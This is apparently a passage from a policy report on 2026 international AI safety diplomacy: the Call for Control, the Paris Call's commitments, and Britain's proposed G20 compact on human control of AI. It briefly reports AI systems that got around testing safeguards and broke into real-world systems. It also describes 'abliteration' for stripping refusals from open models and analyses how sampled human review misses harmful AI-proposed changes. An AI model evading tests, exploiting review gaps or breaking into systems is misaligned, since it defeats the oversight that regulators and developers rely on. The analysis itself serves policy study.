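Britain has leaned towards Washington. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Britain has a lot to lose from a quarrel with the United States because its AI Security Institute relies on American companies for early access to their models. The Trump administration had already asked those companies to stop giving the institute early access, before changing its mind.

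France has put more effort into European alternatives. On 2 December Macron's office announced a public-private initiative to research "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe controls (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Within days of the June cut-off, the European AI Forum had demanded a summit on AI sovereignty, complaining that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine".

Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, made a more modest case for independence. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, she compared computing power with national emergency supplies. Computing power can't be stored like grain, because machines age and need energy and staff, but a country should still know who controls its supply and what happens if it loses access. Valtonen said this had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. A country could follow her advice by securing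 enough computers to run an existing open model in an emergency.

These choices affect safety agreements. If Europe builds its own frontier models, it will have more bargaining power, and its testers can examine those models without asking Washington. But another developer will also have joined the race, and a government that has just paid to catch up will be reluctant to accept a rule that slows it down. Valtonen's version avoids most of that problem.

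### The United Nations in September

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. It had first done so in July 2023, when Britain held its presidency. Unlike the G7 and G20, the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them, so the Council can't impose a rule on either of the two leading AI powers without that power's consent. Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, presents the Council's September discussions as unprecedented.

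Burnham used his first speech at the UN to call for global rules on AI and promised to pursue them through Britain's G20 presidency. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that he argued governments, rather than technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI. He also presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

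Donald Trump rejects such global rules, as Stan noted. At the Security Council's AI debate a year earlier, Michael Kratsios of the White House had already rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. But China wants the UN to be the main forum.

The two governments did make some progress that week, but outside the UN. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on the day the Council met in New York, and by the end of the visit he and Trump had agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. This suggests that the United States objects less to talking about AI risks than to giving an international body authority over them.

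UN Secretary-General António Guterres then urged governments in November to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). That timetable overlaps with Britain's, but Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

### The Call for Control

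Two days before the Council met, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its reasons include recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems.

The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
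- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The last request is the most ambitious in any of the recent texts because it covers both thresholds and a body that could check compliance. But the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" it. They also used the words "call for" and didn't commit to any of these steps themselves, so a signatory can fail to share incident reports without breaking a promise.

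The signatories are an unusually mixed group. They include Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and no earlier frontier safety text had included all of these countries. However, very few companies that build frontier models are based in them. France was missing at the launch, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, and so were Britain, Japan, the United States and China.

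### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron then organised his own declaration. On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers discussed AI safety at the Élysée Palace and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed.

Published versions differ. The Prime Minister of Canada listed six governments and ten companies on the day, and noted that the list was still changing. The next day, Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and left out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without explanation. Canada's page also named four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch list, from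 10 November, is the most recent for governments and companies:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

Some accounts still give the earlier figures. Of the first six governments, all except France, the host, had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. The later additions, Britain and Japan, matter more because both belong to the G7 and have institutes that test frontier models.

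| | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No | No |
| China | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Britain and Japan | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the G20's 21 members have signed at least one of these texts, according to the published lists. The other 12 include the United States, China, Russia and India.

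Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Nor did xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Macron's later claim to have obtained commitments "from everyone" was therefore overstated.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

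The Paris Call has three parts, on evaluation, accountability and alerts. Each opens with a fairly firm sentence, but the details often use weaker verbs. In the table, "firm" verbs include "commit" and "agree", and "soft" verbs include "recognize" and "acknowledge".

| Promise | Who makes it | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Establish a common framework for evaluation | Everyone | Firm |
| Publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | Everyone | Firm |
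| Comply with safety standards of national authorities | Everyone | Firm |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Firm |
| Build mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Firm |
| Address the removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | Soft |
| Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Governments | Soft |
| Align incident categories and share news of serious incidents | Everyone | Soft |
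| Offer safe channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Firm |

**Evaluation.** The signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They set no date or thresholds for it. They "recognize" the role that the network of testing institutes could play, but don't commit to one. Only four of the nine governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are members of that network in their own right.

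The promise to publish findings is more useful. Companies mostly describe their testing programmes in their Hiroshima reports, whereas the Paris signatories agreed to publish results in a comparable format and create a public repository. Outsiders could easily check whether the repository exists and what is in it. The main weakness is the word "non-sensitive", because the signatories didn't specify who decides which findings qualify. A developer could call an embarrassing result sensitive, though some results really are, such as a test in which a model successfully helped with a biological weapon.

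**Accountability.** The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". These are standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the clause adds little in countries that have none. In the EU, companies already have to comply with the AI Act. Britain has no dedicated AI law, so a British minister can agree to this clause without asking developers to do anything new.

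Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms can therefore continue to do so. In the Call for Control, leaders had asked for mandatory testing, a stronger demand that was easier to make because the text needed no company's signature.

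The promise about shutdowns goes further, committing developers to build mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model, "including during training and internal use". This wording matters because the EU's AI Act has a gap for internal models, and the most capable model in existence could be one of them.

But installing a switch doesn't commit a company to using it. At Seoul, developers had at least promised to hold back a model that crossed their own thresholds. The Paris Call doesn't specify what would trigger a shutdown, who could order one, or how often the developer should test the switch. It also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open model running on other people's computers.

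The June cut-off shows why allies might care who orders a shutdown. A model that runs on an American company's servers is easy to stop if it starts attacking hospitals, but Washington can also take it away from a European hospital that depends on it. Signatories that want dependable shutdowns and dependable access will need rules for both, and the Paris Call covers only shutdowns.

Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards from open models, for example through "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The soft wording is unsurprising, since Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish model weights and Hugging Face hosts them for others. Governments likewise only "recognize" the need to clarify who pays when an AI system causes large-scale damage, including across borders. A firm promise would have required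 them to change their laws.

**Alerts.** The final part begins with a commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning. But in the sentence that would put this into practice, the signatories only recognise the value of aligning their incident categories, sharing timely information, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They haven't agreed to build an alert system or even decided they need one. The G7 chair's statement three weeks earlier was just as tentative about a new group to coordinate alerts.

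One strength of the wording is that it covers "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents, so it would include a near miss in a laboratory. Most current reporting laws leave such cases out.

Governments made a firmer commitment on whistleblowing, promising confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. Several signatories already have general whistleblower laws, but these often protect only people who report a breach of the law, and an AI engineer may be worried about something legal. A government could keep this promise without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and the channels would give regulators some information that companies had left out of their reports.

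The word "verification" also appears in the later Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in Canada's version. It is listed with transparency, incident reporting and risk management as an area where the signatories want quick results. In September the same word had described a job for a possible international institution. The addition is welcome but changes very little on its own, because the three commitments don't explain what anyone would verify, or how.

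### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said that the declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. In September 2025 CeSIA had already helped to organise a global appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026, meaning things that AI systems should never do or that nobody should use them for. The Paris Call contains no red lines and no shared limits on risk.

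The criticism describes the text accurately. Signatories face no penalty for ignoring it, and no one is responsible for checking whether they comply. The record of earlier pledges also gives little reason to expect compliance. Mistral AI signed in Paris although, according to METR's December 2025 count, it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

In the declaration's defence, governments can't enforce a shared limit until they can measure whether a model has crossed it, and the promised common framework could help with that. Macron might also have won fewer signatures with strict limits, although he didn't get the American or Chinese ones even without them. A fair test would be whether the repository of findings exists by the next AI summit. On the five-stage scale, the Paris Call has reached only stage 1 among its signatories.

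### The G20 between Miami and Manchester

The G20 includes the members that the Paris Call lacks. But the American presidency of 2026 treated AI as part of innovation, and safety wasn't among its four priorities. The leaders don't meet in Miami until mid-December, and the United States, as host, is unlikely to propose global AI rules there because it rejects them.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, with a summit in Manchester. Burnham set out his plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of parliamentary committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. He told them that nations should urgently "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

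Burnham was answering Liam Byrne, an MP who asked about companies starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. It considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

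Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, refers to four principles of oversight. Most of these ideas are already in the Call for Control or the Paris Call, but the attempt to get every G20 member to accept them is new.

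### What "human control" would mean

The compact's central principle is easy to support, and Trump and Xi have both used similar language, at least about military decisions. But how burdensome it is depends heavily on the definition, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a developer's model proposes 500 changes a day to the software that will train its successor, but the company's engineers only have time to read 50 of them properly. The G20 could define human control in at least three ways.

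| Definition | Changes made per day | What engineers see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans can stop the system | 500 | Whatever they choose to look at |
| Humans check a random sample | 500 | 50 |
| Humans approve every change | 50 | All 50 |

Under the loosest definition, the developer needs only a working off switch, so complying with the compact would take almost no effort. Sampling also takes little effort, but it misses a lot. Each of the 500 changes has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so if five are harmful, the chance that the engineers see at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

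If engineers must approve every change, they can catch far more, but this part of the work runs at a tenth of the speed. A country that imposed this rule alone would expect its rivals to pull ahead, so its choice would resemble the prisoner's dilemma over early release. The G20 could probably agree on the loosest definition within a year. The strictest would deal better with the danger described in the AI Security Institute's letter, but each government would want proof that the others were following it, and nobody has a reliable way to count the changes inside a foreign laboratory.

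### Objections to the compact

According to Enikos, Britain's G20 plan faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, as well as internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can use its presidency to secure global guardrails against a loss of control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

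Others object to the order of Britain's plans. The government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a British law that differed from a later G20 text would soon need rewriting, and developers might release their models elsewhere first if Britain alone made them wait for testing.

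The case for legislating first is probably stronger. Britain would be asking 20 other members to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require. California, New York and the EU have legislated without waiting for a global agreement, and Britain could copy parts of their laws with little extra burden on developers, who already comply with them. A law would also remain in force if the Manchester talks failed, whereas waiting would then leave Britain with neither a law nor an agreement.

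Britain's claim to be an honest broker is also open to question. It is an American ally with close intelligence ties and is now building a defence partnership on AI, so Beijing has little reason to regard it as neutral. Britain did persuade both the United States and China to sign the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm. But the declaration required very little of either country, and China stayed out when the Seoul summit moved on to shared risk thresholds.

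### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

The United States and China would each find different parts of the compact hard to accept.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | A limit on how American companies use AI in their own research | The same limit while trying to catch up |
| Incident reporting | Telling a group that includes Russia about failures of American models | Telling foreigners about incidents it would normally keep quiet |
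| Independent checks | Test results that foreign governments can question | Evaluators who don't answer to the state |
| Forum | An international text on AI safety | A text from a British-led process outside the UN |

The Trump administration may find the forum the hardest part of the plan to accept, since it has already accepted several of the ideas in other settings. Six American companies agreed in September to checks by outside evaluators, and Washington agreed with Beijing on a channel for incidents. Both agreements fit the administration's preference for working directly with companies and with one rival at a time. British negotiators could try to make the compact easier for Washington to sign, though much less useful, by describing it as a summary of what each government does at home, with no new body to supervise it.

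China would probably accept the phrase "human control", since Xi has asked for it. It would also want the compact to cover poorer countries' access to AI and perhaps to include criticism of chip controls, which the United States would refuse. Independent checks are the hardest part for Beijing. China's existing tests mostly look for forbidden content, so an evaluator who could publish findings about a Chinese model's ability to attack a power grid would be new.

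Incident reporting looks easier. The G20 could agree on a short list of events that call for a warning and let each government choose whom to warn. The United States and China could then use their own channel for the most sensitive cases and still meet the commitment.

If they won't sign, Britain could fall back on a "coalition of the willing", as Enikos's headline calls it. Its members would have to offer something the Paris Call doesn't. For example, they could make independent testing a condition for selling advanced models to their governments, or agree a deadline for warning one another. The coalition could affect American companies without Washington's signature, because those companies want to sell to its members' governments. It would have much less influence on developers in China, and Washington could respond with tariffs or another cut-off.

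The schedule of G7 and G20 chairs helps Britain somewhat. A frontier safety text would normally be easier to negotiate in the G7, but the United States will chair that group in 2027, so the G20 may be the better place for an ally to try. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit and has its own law on the largest models, is due to chair the G20 in 2028. It is more likely than most hosts to ask members what they have done about a promise made in Manchester, if the promise is specific enough to check.
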